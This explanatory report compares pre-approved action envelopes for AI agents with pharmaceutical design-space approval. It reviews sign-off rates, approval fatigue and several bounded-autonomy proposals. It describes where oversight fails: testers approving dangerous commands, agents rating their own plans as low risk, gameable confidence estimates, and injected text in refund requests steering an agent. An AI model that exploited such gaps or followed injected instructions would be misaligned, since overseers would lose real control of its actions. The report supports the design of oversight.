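# Pre-approved action envelopes for AI agents, assessed by pharmaceutical design-space practice

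## What would it mean to approve an AI agent's actions in advance?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions through tools, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. Organisations commonly control agents through sign-off, where a person approves each consequential action before the agent carries it out. An alternative is an action envelope, a set of actions and conditions that someone approves in advance and within which the agent may act without sign-off.

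Drug manufacturing already has an established form of advance approval. A regulator can approve a "design space", the combinations of inputs and process settings that the manufacturer has shown to assure product quality. The manufacturer may then change the process within that space without new regulatory approval. Whether comparable evidence could support an AI agent's envelope is an open question. It matters in practice because signing off on each action is hard to sustain.

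### Approving an act and approving a region

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. A language model plans a step towards the task. Software around the model turns that plan into an action, such as a payment, and returns the outcome to the model, which plans the next step. The loop lets an agent change course when something fails, but it also means that nobody can list all the steps beforehand. The surrounding software can contain checkpoints, where the loop halts until a person approves the next action.

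When Anthropic introduced an alternative in March 2026, its programming agent Claude Code needed approval by default for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval at run time in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined. They note that one request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of approval prompts.

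Some of these products already let people approve more than one act at a time. According to OpenAI, a user of Codex, its programming agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. The second choice is a small envelope. A larger one is the sandbox, a technical boundary on which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. Sandboxes remove most approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and only the other 720 would have interrupted anyone. Anthropic reports that its own sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to InfoQ (2026).

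A person who approves a region must judge actions that no agent has yet proposed, possibly in combinations nobody has pictured, whereas a person who approves a single payment can check its amount, recipient and reason. Mistakes can also do more harm, because a badly drawn region lets through every bad action of the same type until somebody notices, while a careless sign-off on one action lets through only that action. The approver of a region therefore needs evidence about how actions turn out across the whole of it, not just in a few typical cases. At the boundary, the agent must stop or ask. Handing the decision to a person there is called escalation, and the whole arrangement is called bounded autonomy.

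### How well sign-off works

An envelope only has to improve on the review that people actually carry out, not on that of a perfect reviewer. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Those rates are weak evidence of inattention, because an attentive person will also approve nearly all requests if nearly all are harmless. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer, a second agent used only to judge requests to leave the sandbox, approves 99.1% of them, and boredom can't be the reason. The more important measure is how people respond to the rare request that they ought to refuse.

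A research vendor working for Anthropic put 1,053 paid testers through coding sessions and, partway through each one, replaced the text of a single permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic published this result in the announcement that made its automated reviewer the default, so it had a commercial interest in manual review looking weak. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, which probably made them less careful than usual. But 13.6% is very low, and would still be low after a generous correction for these problems.

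Other experiments give higher numbers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. With an ordinary prompt, which shows only a short description of the next step, participants stopped 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45%). Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, for example buying travel insurance nobody had requested. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven on average.

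The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% may be partly due to how often unsafe actions appeared. Half the requests in the volunteers' trials were unsafe, as were seven of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt in a session that could include more than fifty. Real use looks closer to Anthropic's test, since the automated reviewer refused seven of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot. The comparison is loose because the tasks also differed, and a shell command is harder to read than a plain sentence about insurance. As a working baseline, ordinary sign-off stops between about one in seven and three in five unsafe actions, and the lower figure is the better guess when unsafe actions are rare.

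Repetition itself may dull attention, an effect usually called approval fatigue. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Some of that fall could be selection, since people who reach their fiftieth prompt may have clicked quickly from the start. But people also report becoming less careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, 20.6% said they approve by default, and fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then found the requests much alike: "So after that, I stopped caring". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues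 that long use of automation also wears away the skills an overseer needs, though it is a position paper and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

Attention doesn't fade equally for all requests, however. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's usage measurements, which suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may reject plans more because of their taste in software than because of safety concerns. Even so, people seem more willing to push back on a whole plan than on one more small step in a long series.

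When Hossain and colleagues showed reviewers the original instructions, the relevant history and the combined effect of the action, unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 24.2%, but the median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33. Someone who faces dozens of prompts per task is unlikely to spend that long on each.

Many users have meanwhile stopped signing off on each action and have approved their own regions in advance, without evidence that those regions are safe. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which in practice lets it do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents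 harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking.

Advance approval is therefore not enough by itself, as Yan's experiment shows more sharply. One group of participants wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Their prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 on average, yet they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who approved every action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions to the moment of action, and they then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Having fewer prompts did not make them more attentive to each one. An envelope has to decide cases in advance, and whoever draws it up needs grounds for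 those decisions.

### The vocabulary of tablet-making

Drug makers have a method for finding grounds for advance approval. Their terms come from ICH Q8(R2), an international guideline on pharmaceutical development. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains in *ICH Q8 (R2) Pharmaceutical development* that a company can create a basis for more flexible regulation by demonstrating greater understanding of its process.

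Suppose a factory presses powder into tablets (the numbers here are invented). At least 80% of the drug must dissolve within 30 minutes, or patients won't absorb the dose in time. Dissolution is a critical quality attribute, a measurable property that must stay within limits for the product to be acceptable. Pressing harder slows dissolution by packing the tablet more tightly, and mixing the powder with lubricant for longer slows it by coating the grains in a film that repels water. Press force and mixing time are therefore critical process parameters, settings whose variation affects a critical quality attribute.

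The factory aims for a force of 10 kilonewtons and five minutes of mixing. When it keeps the mixing at five minutes and varies the force, tablets pass from 6 to 18 kilonewtons. This is the proven acceptable range for force, the range of one setting that gives acceptable product while all other settings stay constant. With the force held at 10 kilonewtons, the range for mixing time is 2 to 15 minutes. Tablets might still pass above 18 kilonewtons, up to perhaps 21. The point beyond which they can no longer meet the dissolution limit is the edge of failure, and the factory may or may not have looked for it.

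A design space covers combinations of settings, and the factory has to show that those combinations work. It can't assume that everything inside the rectangle formed by the two ranges is safe. QbDWorks' *Design Space in QbD* quotes the guideline: "A combination of proven acceptable ranges does not constitute a design space." For example, 18 kilonewtons together with 15 minutes of mixing could fail, because each slows dissolution and the factory never tried them together.

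A design space can include properties of the raw material as well as machine settings. For example, some deliveries of powder are damper than others. The factory can't choose how damp a supplier's powder is the way it chooses the force of a press, so it can only test each sack and accept or reject it.

### A shop's refund agent

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to pay refunds. The agent reads each request, looks up the order, decides whether the shop owes the money, and pays through a payment tool. Its target setting is 20 refunds a day of 40 euros each, or 800 euros a day. Under sign-off, a manager approves every payment, about 7,300 a year if the shop operates every day.

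Four variables describe what the agent is doing: the refund amount, the number of refunds per day, the age of the customer's account, and whether the request contains outside text. Outside text is anything the shop did not write, such as a pasted email or a courier's letter, beyond the form's fixed fields, such as an order number or a reason from a menu. The manager could probably stop checking a 40-euro refund to a two-year-old account with only the fixed fields filled in, but not a 400-euro refund to an account opened yesterday with a courier's letter attached. An envelope would have to specify where between these two cases the agent must escalate, and the reason for drawing the line there.

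If the drug makers' method carries over, each of their terms should have a counterpart.

| Drug manufacturing | Tablet factory | AI agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical process parameter | Press force, mixing time | Tool setting | Amount per refund, refunds per day |
| Raw material | Powder and its dampness | Incoming data | The request, with its account age and any text from outside |
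| Critical quality attribute | 80% of the drug dissolves in 30 minutes | Acceptable outcome | The right sum goes, once, to a customer whom the shop owes |
| Proven acceptable range | Forces that pass with mixing at five minutes | Values of one variable that give acceptable outcomes while the others stay constant | Amounts that turn out well at 20 refunds a day, with the same kind of account and request |
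| Design space | Combinations of force, time and dampness that pass | Action envelope | Combinations of all four variables that turn out well |
| Edge of failure | Force beyond which too little of the drug dissolves | Point beyond which outcomes stop being acceptable | Amount beyond which wrong payments exceed what the shop can accept |

The correspondence is a hypothesis, and parts of it already look weak. A laboratory can measure dissolution the same afternoon, but a wrong refund may be found only weeks later, when somebody checks the accounts. Damp powder can spoil a tablet, but it can't carry instructions to the press, whereas a customer, or a stranger who wrote the attached letter, can put instructions into a request and the agent may follow them. The shop may also have picked too few variables. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in wording among the known weaknesses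 of language models, so two requests that match on all four variables could still lead to different payments.

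## How does a drug maker get an operating region approved in advance?

A drug company that wants room to adjust its process has to ask a regulator, usually in its application to sell the drug. The procedure comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on technical guidelines. ICH's *Pharmaceutical Development Q8(R2)* (2009) describes the minimum that regulators expect of every application and a more demanding approach called quality by design. A company that meets only the minimum typically studies one variable at a time, fixes its settings and relies on tests of the finished product. Under quality by design, a company studies how variables together affect the product and can then propose a design space. The regulator judges the proposal by the knowledge behind it, not by the volume of data.

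### From the patient's needs to a proposed region

The company begins with a target product profile, which summarizes what the finished medicine should be and contains no machine settings. For the tablet factory, this might be a 50-milligram tablet that patients swallow, that keeps for two years in its bottle and releases the drug in time for the body to absorb it.

The company derives its critical quality attributes from the profile. For tablets, these usually concern purity, strength, drug release and stability. The *Q8, Q9, & Q10 Questions and Answers Appendix* (2012), a set of clarifications that ICH wrote and the US Food and Drug Administration issued, bases an attribute's criticality mainly on how severe the harm would be if it failed. Making failure less likely through better controls doesn't make the attribute less critical. By the same reasoning, paying the wrong person remains a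 critical failure for the refund agent however rarely it happens. A process setting can lose its critical status, though, because the company also judges settings by how likely a problem is and how easily someone would detect it.

A team then lists everything that could affect those attributes. ICH's sample diagram for a tablet contains more than thirty candidates, including the spray rate during granulation and operator training. The team scores each candidate by probability, severity and detectability, and studies the highest-ranked ones in the laboratory. In its application, the company has to explain which variables it considered and which it included, and it should point out any that it never varied. The refund agent's four variables did not come from such an exercise. A fuller list would include the wording of the request, the version of the language model and the other tools the agent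 can use. The shop would also have to disclose which of these it kept constant during testing.

In the laboratory, the company changes several settings at once in a planned pattern to detect interactions, where the safe range of one variable depends on the value of another. It doesn't have to test every combination, but it has to justify its selection by the risk ranking and by how much freedom it wants. Under the 2012 clarifications, the company should also report the settings it held constant, any variation in raw materials that could make the predictions inaccurate, and the statistical power of the experiment (its chance of detecting a real effect).

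Past production records can help, but FDA's *Q8, Q9, and Q10 Questions and Answers (R5)* (2026) warns that a plant which has always run within narrow ranges on the same equipment may need new experiments, because its records may not show how the variables interact or what happens outside those ranges. A shop that tried to set an envelope from its refund log would have the same problem. If the manager has only approved refunds of about 40 euros, even a long log contains almost no information about what happens at 400 euros.

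The company uses its results to build a model, based on physics, statistics or both, that predicts each quality attribute from the settings. FDA guidance sorts models by how much depends on them. Low-impact models only help with development. Medium-impact models help to assure quality alongside other checks, and most design-space models are in this category. A model has high impact when its prediction is itself significant evidence of quality, for example when a company calculates how fast a tablet dissolves instead of measuring it. High-impact models need the fullest validation, including a comparison with batches that weren't used to build the model.

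### A worked example from a drug mill

Bitterlich, Mihorko and Juhnke (2024), of Novartis and Roche, describe how to develop such a region on full-size equipment in *Design Space and Control Strategy*. Their mill uses small, hard beads to grind a poorly soluble drug in water so that the body can absorb it better. The critical quality attribute is the average particle size, and they assume that 120 to 180 nanometres is acceptable.

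The model, E = S × N, comes from the physics of grinding. E is the energy the mill puts into each kilogram of the mixture, S is the energy of a bead collision, and N measures the number of collisions. The 22 trials used batches of 62 to 175 kilograms and varied the speed of the mill and the flow through it. The number of passes through the mill was a poor predictor of particle size by itself. Particle size varied by up to about 18% (relative standard deviation) at the same number of passes, compared with less than 3.5% at the same energy per kilogram. The design space is a hexagon on a chart of energy per kilogram against number of passes. The factory can choose any batch size in the tested range, provided that the run ends inside the hexagon.

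Even with this model, Bitterlich and colleagues kept a test of particle size after every batch. The control system calculates a batch's position on the chart from its weight, the motor's power and the measured flow. If someone weighs the batch wrongly or a flow sensor fails, the system can place the batch inside the hexagon when it is outside, and the chart's limits won't reveal the error. An agent's envelope has the same weakness. If the shop's database gives the wrong age for an account, a refund can appear to satisfy every condition and still fall outside the region the shop tested.

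### The proposal and the rule

A company can describe its region as a set of ranges or as an equation, and it can claim a smaller, simpler area than its experiments support if that is easier to operate. An illustrative table in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations for pharmaceutical product lifecycle management* sets a blender at 20 revolutions per minute for 20 minutes. The version with a design space allows 10 to 20 revolutions per minute for 15 to 25 minutes. The company doesn't have to find the edge of failure, but it must show how its controls will keep the process inside the boundary. This is harder near the edges, where ordinary variation can push the process outside.

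The regulator then assesses the proposal. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers* (2017), a company should consider how far the region exceeds ordinary variation, whether any part of it carries more risk than the rest, and how much the other checks contribute to quality. A region that allows more freedom needs more justification.

Once the regulator approves the region, working within it "is not considered as a change", in ICH's wording. Moving outside it is a change for which the company would normally have to go back to the regulator first.

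### Three ranges and the freedom each one grants

Applications often contain other ranges that look like a design space but permit less. The European Medicines Agency wrote its 2017 answers to distinguish them. The normal operating range covers unavoidable variation around a setting's target and does not permit deliberate change. A proven acceptable range lets the company deliberately change only one setting while the others stay at their targets. A design space lets it change several settings together. The figures in the table are invented.

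| Range | What the company may do | Tablet factory | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operating range | Nothing deliberate | A press set to 10 kilonewtons delivers 9.5 to 10.5 | Refunds drift between 17 and 23 a day because customers decide when to ask |
| Proven acceptable range | Move one target within its range | Aim for 14 kilonewtons, with mixing still at five minutes | Raise the usual refund to 60 euros, still at about 20 a day |
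| Design space | Move several targets within the approved combinations | Aim for 14 kilonewtons and eight minutes, if the region includes that pair | Pay 60-euro refunds at 30 a day, if the envelope includes that pair |

A proven acceptable range also needs the regulator's approval. The company can then move its target within the range under its own quality system, but it must report any unexpected result to the authorities immediately.

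When two settings interact, the company can either put both into a design space or claim a proven acceptable range for one and hold the other at its target. The tablet factory therefore couldn't register independent ranges for press force and mixing time. Similarly, a shop that caps the refund amount and the daily number of refunds separately, and never tests them together, has evidence at best for moving one of them at a time.

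None of these freedoms is compulsory. A company can register fixed settings and ask the regulator whenever it wants to change them.

### What the approval leaves in place

Once a design space is approved, a company can change its process settings within that space without further approval from the regulator. The company's own controls still apply, and FDA guidance sets out several of them. The company must manage each change through its internal change system, and inspectors can check that it did. As with any product, it also needs a control strategy, which is the planned set of tests, limits and monitoring that assures quality. If the process accidentally leaves the design space, for example because a machine fails, the company must investigate and record a deviation. Its application should also propose a substitute check for use if a monitoring instrument breaks down.

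Even when the process stays inside the region, someone has to release each batch before the tablets can go to patients. FDA describes batch release as the final decision to put the product on the market. It includes an independent review of the test results and manufacturing records against criteria fixed beforehand. A designated expert, the Qualified Person, is responsible for release in the European Union, and the head of the quality unit is responsible in the United States. They look at the environment and equipment as well as the product, and the company has to resolve any deviation before release. The same manufacturing rules apply to this decision whether or not the company used quality by design.

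Companies can reduce testing before release by using real-time release testing, in which they judge quality from measurements taken during production. They may not need to test the finished product at all. For sterilisation, for example, a company can rely on the recorded temperature, pressure and time. According to FDA guidance, a suitable combination of process controls and material properties can give more assurance than a final test. The results still go to the person who decides on release. If they fail, the company has to investigate and can't release the batch by running a conventional test on the finished tablets instead.

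Some drug processes also adjust themselves to differences in the incoming material. ICH allows for this as an "adaptive process step". In the tablet factory, a control system could measure the powder's dampness and change the press force to suit it, without anyone approving the new force. This is the closest drug manufacturing comes to an agent acting freely inside an envelope. The European Medicines Agency accepts that the region alone can assure the quality of the material from a production step, without a supporting check during the process. A person still decides whether the batch leaves the factory.

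### Which approval resembles sign-off?

Drug makers can change a process within an approved design space without asking the regulator, but this doesn't mean an agent with an approved envelope should be able to act without sign-off. A regulator's approval of a process change covers how the company will make tablets from then on. Sign-off is a decision about whether one particular action may take effect, and is often the last human check before the action affects somebody outside the organisation. In that respect it is closer to batch release, which is still required when there is a design space.

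If the shop copied drug practice literally, the manager could raise the usual refund from 40 to 60 euros without asking the owner, as long as the envelope covered the new amount. The manager would still have to release the payments.

Who moves within the region, and how often, also differs. A tablet factory usually picks a setting and makes many tablets with it. The refund agent gets a new combination of amount, account age and text with every request, and customers choose most of it. Adaptive process steps narrow this difference, but they respond to a few measured properties of a powder by a rule that engineers wrote beforehand, while the refund agent has to interpret a customer's letter.

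Drug practice gives some support for fewer human decisions. One release decision covers a whole batch, so nobody inspects and approves each tablet. The evidence can come from process records if the company has shown that they predict quality. A shop could imitate this by letting the agent prepare refunds during the day while separate software checks each one against the envelope. In the evening, the manager would review the records, settle any deviations and release the day's payments together. The manager would then make 365 decisions a year instead of about 7,300. This might also improve the review, since volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see the history and the combined effect.

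This works for refunds because customers can wait until the evening for their money, just as a factory can keep a batch in its warehouse until someone releases it. Many agent actions can't wait. An agent can't take back an email once it has sent it, and a command that deletes files on a live server takes effect immediately. A person would have to approve each such action beforehand, which brings back sign-off. An organisation that wants to drop sign-off for these actions can use drug makers' methods for studying a region, but it can't cite their practice as a precedent for acting without a final human decision.

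### Why few companies ask for a design space

Design spaces are also uncommon. Bitterlich and colleagues report that, on average, 8% of European submissions between 2009 and 2023 included one, compared with 2% of Japanese submissions between 2009 and 2018. Both figures come from earlier work. The Japanese figure comes from *Impact of Quality by Design Development on the Review Period* (Kajiwara, Kamizato and Shikano, 2020). The European figure probably comes from a 2024 article by Simões, Veiga and Vitorino, which is about pharmaceutical development and recent enough to cover 2023. Because that source is less certain, the 8% is better treated as a rough figure.

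The European average may also obscure a rise in design-space claims. Between 2014 and 2019 the European Union approved 271 medicines on full dossiers, and the regulator's public assessment reports identify 104 of them (38%) as developed through quality by design. That share did not grow over the six years, but design-space claims rose from 6% in 2016 to 35% in 2018, probably as a share of the quality-by-design products only. These counts depend on what the public reports mention, so they may miss companies that used the methods without naming them.

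In Japan, companies have adopted quality-by-design analysis much more readily than the operating freedom it can support. Nakayama, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Established Conditions and Use of Quality by Design Principles during Drug Development*, found elements of quality by design in 4% of new drug approvals in 2009 and 76% in 2023. The count is generous because it includes any product whose review report contained a term such as "control strategy". Still, it suggests that many companies find it useful to understand their process whether or not they ask for more operating freedom.

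A survey by the IQ Consortium, a group of drug companies, gives some of the reasons companies don't ask for approval of a design space. *Current Approaches to Design Space Development and Regulatory Applications for Drug Products* (2024) reports only 14 responses, but they represent a large share of the big companies that develop new drugs. The companies agreed that developing a design space improves their understanding of the process. However, they had not gained all the manufacturing flexibility that a filed design space should bring, and they had trouble persuading all their own departments that it was worth having. Regulators' expectations also appeared to differ between countries, which matters to a company that sells the same tablet in many of them.

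Nakayama and colleagues found similar reluctance about a related tool called established conditions, a list of the parts of a process that a company can't change without a regulatory procedure. Among the surveyed companies that had applied for new drug approvals, only four of 21 had defined such conditions in the United States and one of 20 in Europe. The most common reason was that nobody required it. Others were that staff didn't understand the tool, its benefit was unclear, and an unfamiliar proposal might delay the drug's approval. Europe also lacked a legal framework for these conditions at the time, so the European figure is weak evidence of what companies wanted.

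Low uptake means that there is less precedent than the guidelines alone suggest, and that companies often decide the freedom isn't worth what it takes to get it. It doesn't show that design spaces are unsafe or that they fail once approved. The trade-off could be different for an agent. A factory that rarely changes its settings saves only a few regulatory filings, but the shop's manager has to approve every payment, so the shop has more to gain from a well-tested region.

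A small shop may also be less able to pay for an approved operating region. Of the 494 medicines of all kinds that the European Union approved between 2014 and 2019, small and medium-sized companies developed 31 and used quality by design for four of them (13%). Larger companies used it for 147 of their 463 (32%). A small shop is unlikely to run designed experiments on its refund agent. The company that sells the agent could run them once for many customers, but each shop would then have to show that its own orders, customers and payment tools resemble those in the tests.

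## How do current proposals draw and enforce an agent's permitted region?

Several proposals from 2026 describe something close to an action envelope, under names such as "delegation envelope" and "Agent Operating Envelope". They describe in detail what such a region should contain and which software should enforce it. They include much less about how the limits were determined, which takes up most of a drug maker's application.

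### Four conditions and a threshold

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the most formal definition. It treats an action as including the operation, its object, the content, the actor's role, the tool and the time. The text "Notify the customer" could mean drafting a message, sending it or asking for permission to send it, and an organisation might let an agent draft but not send.

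The delegation envelope D contains those actions, out of the set A of everything the agent could do, that meet four conditions:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

The symbol ∧ means "and", so an action that fails any one condition is outside the permitted region. The semantic condition σ requires the action to fit what the person asked for. The evidentiary condition ε requires it to rest on admissible information. The procedural condition π covers the tools and steps, and the institutional condition ι covers the agent's authority. A 40-euro refund would meet all four if the customer asked for money rather than a replacement, the order details came from the shop's current records, the agent checked for an earlier refund before paying, and the amount was below the agent's cap.

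The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates or abstains (does nothing) outside it. Armesto and Kolb illustrate this with an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same, the fare rises by no more than a cap of 200, and its information about available flights is less than 15 minutes old. Within these limits it can put a hold on a fare and draft a notification, but it can't buy the ticket without approval. If the fare increase is close to the cap, it asks.

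The formula sorts every action into inside or outside, so it has no category for "close to the cap". A fare increase of 195 meets all four conditions, so the definition does not require the agent to ask about it. Someone has to choose a band around the limit, and Armesto and Kolb give no method for choosing it. A drug maker could base such a band on how much its process normally varies.

Software often can't establish the four conditions with certainty, for example when it has to infer from a customer's wording what the customer wants. A second version of the envelope therefore uses a probability:

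Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) scores how severe the action's effects could be, and α is the confidence required at that severity. The required confidence can rise with severity but never fall. Suppose the shop requires 95% confidence for a 40-euro refund and 99.9% for a 400-euro one (invented figures). If the software assigns 98% confidence to each of the four conditions, and they are independent, its confidence that all four hold is only about 92%, which is too low even for the small refund. The large refund would need about 99.98% on each condition.

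To use the formula, an organisation needs a severity scale, a threshold for each severity, and probabilities that match how often the conditions hold. Armesto and Kolb supply none of these, and they ran no experiment. They acknowledge that an agent's confidence estimates may be miscalibrated or gamed.

They do propose a useful check on any envelope, called stability. The organisation rewords its instructions without changing their meaning, works out the envelope again, and compares the two envelopes. If each permits 100 actions and 90 appear in both, stability is 90 divided by the 110 different actions across the two, or about 0.82. If rewording alone changes the envelope this much, nobody can really be said to have approved its boundary.

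### Contracts between a model and a business application

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) built and tested a bounded system for an application that manages clients, tasks and invoices. The language model has no direct access to the database and can only propose actions from a published list. Each action has a typed contract, a machine-readable form that specifies the fields the model must fill in, the checks those values must pass, who may use the action, and which of the application's own functions will carry it out.

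The software first removes from the list any action the current user isn't permitted to perform. When the model proposes one of the remaining actions, the software checks the permission again, looks for missing fields and applies the same validation rules as for a human user. A person must then confirm sensitive actions, including those with several steps. If a user asks to update John's phone number and there are three Johns, the software returns all three names and changes nothing until the user picks one.

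Sohail and Haider ran 25 tasks, most of them designed to provoke a particular failure, such as a junior user asking to delete a client. They ran each task once with all the protections and once with permission filtering, validation and confirmation switched off. They deliberately used a small, cheap model, GPT-4o-mini.

| | With bounds | Without bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
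| Unsafe changes to data | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks in which a person had to step in | 8 | 0 |
| Average time for a routine action | about 6 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |

The model made both unsafe changes to the wrong client's record, adding a note to one client's and changing the data in another's. The user had permission in each case and the values were valid, so both changes passed the application's ordinary checks. Those checks did stop three unauthorised actions that the missing permission filter would have caught.

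The bounds also helped the agent finish its work. When a request to create a client lacked an email address and phone number, the bounded system listed the missing fields and the model asked the user for them. Without bounds, the model received only a general failure message and guessed values until the third attempt worked.

The safety result is weaker than it looks. Both unsafe changes fell on the unprotected side, which would happen about one time in four even if the protections made no difference. People also confirmed a workflow or chose between clients in eight of the 25 bounded tasks, so the experiment can't show how safe the contracts would be without this form of sign-off.

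Sohail and Haider reply that some protections don't need repeated trials because they are ordinary code. Once the software has removed an action from the list, the model can't use it, whatever it writes. Permission filtering and the separation between workspaces each worked in three of three cases. The check for ambiguous names, which depends partly on what the model submits, worked in three of four. The argument also assumes that the developers wrote the contract correctly. One contract lacked some default values and rejected five attempts in a row until the developers fixed it. That mistake only caused a delay, but a forgotten check would have let bad actions through.

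### Levels of independence

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) sets out a method for an organisation to decide how much a particular agent may do. The result is an Agent Operating Envelope, which lists permitted and prohibited actions, any approvals they need, and the accounts, data, tools and counterparties they may involve. The envelope also sets limits on resources and duration, and the conditions for escalating or revoking the agent's authority. A level from 0 to 4 summarises the envelope. At level 0 the agent only presents information, at level 2 a person approves each consequential action, and at level 3 the agent carries out a defined class of such actions without individual approval.

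Of the 2026 proposals, Cuneo and colleagues' is the closest to a drug application in how it asks for evidence. For each claim that matters, the organisation has to state how it will test the claim, what counts as passing, which versions and workloads the test covers, and how it will treat uncertainty. Cuneo and colleagues also warn that an average accuracy score can hide a small group of unacceptable errors.

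Cuneo and colleagues illustrate their method with a fictional bank assistant that explains bills and arranges payments. The bank would have to show that the system rejects a payment if the payee changes after the client approves it, and that after a timeout the system checks its records and does not pay twice. None of these tests has happened in the example, so the bank authorises only further engineering. Even if the assistant passed them, the client would have to approve every payment, and the bank's existing transaction limits would apply. Cuneo and colleagues say that nobody has validated the method empirically.

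*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out similar levels of autonomy for AI systems that write, defend and attack software. At the level of bounded autonomy, the machine works within "a pre-authorised envelope of reversible, bounded-consequence actions". A person can halt it and audits a sample of its actions afterwards. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because an error that someone can undo is only a setback.

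Four of his five criteria decide whether an action qualifies for full autonomy. The action must be easy to reverse, have minor consequences, have inputs that are hard for an adversary to manipulate, and be checkable by something independent of the model. The fifth criterion is whether there is time for human review. An action qualifies for bounded autonomy if it meets three of the first four criteria, or if there is no time for human review and it is either reversible or easy to verify. For instance, blocking a suspicious network address for an hour qualifies because the block expires by itself.

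The rule sets a sensible boundary for the refund agent. A 40-euro refund based only on fixed form fields has minor consequences, the shop can check it against the order database, and a stranger has little opportunity to influence it. It fails only on reversibility, because the shop can't easily get the money back, so it qualifies for bounded autonomy. If the request includes a pasted letter, an adversary could use the letter to influence the agent. The refund then fails on two criteria, and a manager should approve it individually.

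However, Ghanem's rule conflicts with his own definition. He defines the envelope as containing only reversible actions, but his rule admits an irreversible action if it is urgent and easy to verify. He also leaves the meaning of "high" and "low" to a named person in the organisation, who must record the choice. The shop therefore knows what to consider, but still has to set the amount up to which a refund counts as minor, whether that is 40 euros or 150.

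### Permissions that depend on the environment

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes permissions for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Software teams usually keep separate copies of a system for development, staging (a final rehearsal), and production (use by real customers), and the proposed permissions differ for each.

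| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change for review | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person merges it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to a person | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

Podala Narasimha's software checks a command's details as well as its type. For example, an agent may change how many copies of a service are running but may not set the number to zero, which would switch the service off. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces this rule, and the cluster's own control software enforces it again in case somebody bypasses the gateway. He reports no measured rates of failure or attack. He also accepts that his rules can block known bad commands but can't determine whether a permitted command is wise.

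Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training page for developers, recommends a similar scheme in which the agent's permissions widen over time. At first the agent only proposes changes. Later it may merge low-risk changes, then deploy to staging, and finally deploy to production with approval. Microsoft advises teams to relax the controls as the agent proves reliable, but doesn't suggest how much evidence of reliability they need.

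Microsoft's sample code also has a weakness, because the agent rates the risk of its own plan. A script reads the rating and, if it is "low", carries out the plan without asking anyone. The script applies this rule every time, but the rule depends only on the agent's rating. A refund agent that could label its own payments "low risk" would in effect set its own envelope.

### What coding agents do now

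According to Anthropic's documentation, users of Claude Code can write rules that allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. The program checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first rule that matches. A broad "ask" rule therefore overrides a narrow "allow" rule. A "deny" rule for a whole tool hides the tool from the model, while a "deny" rule for shell commands that begin with "rm" (delete) blocks only those commands.

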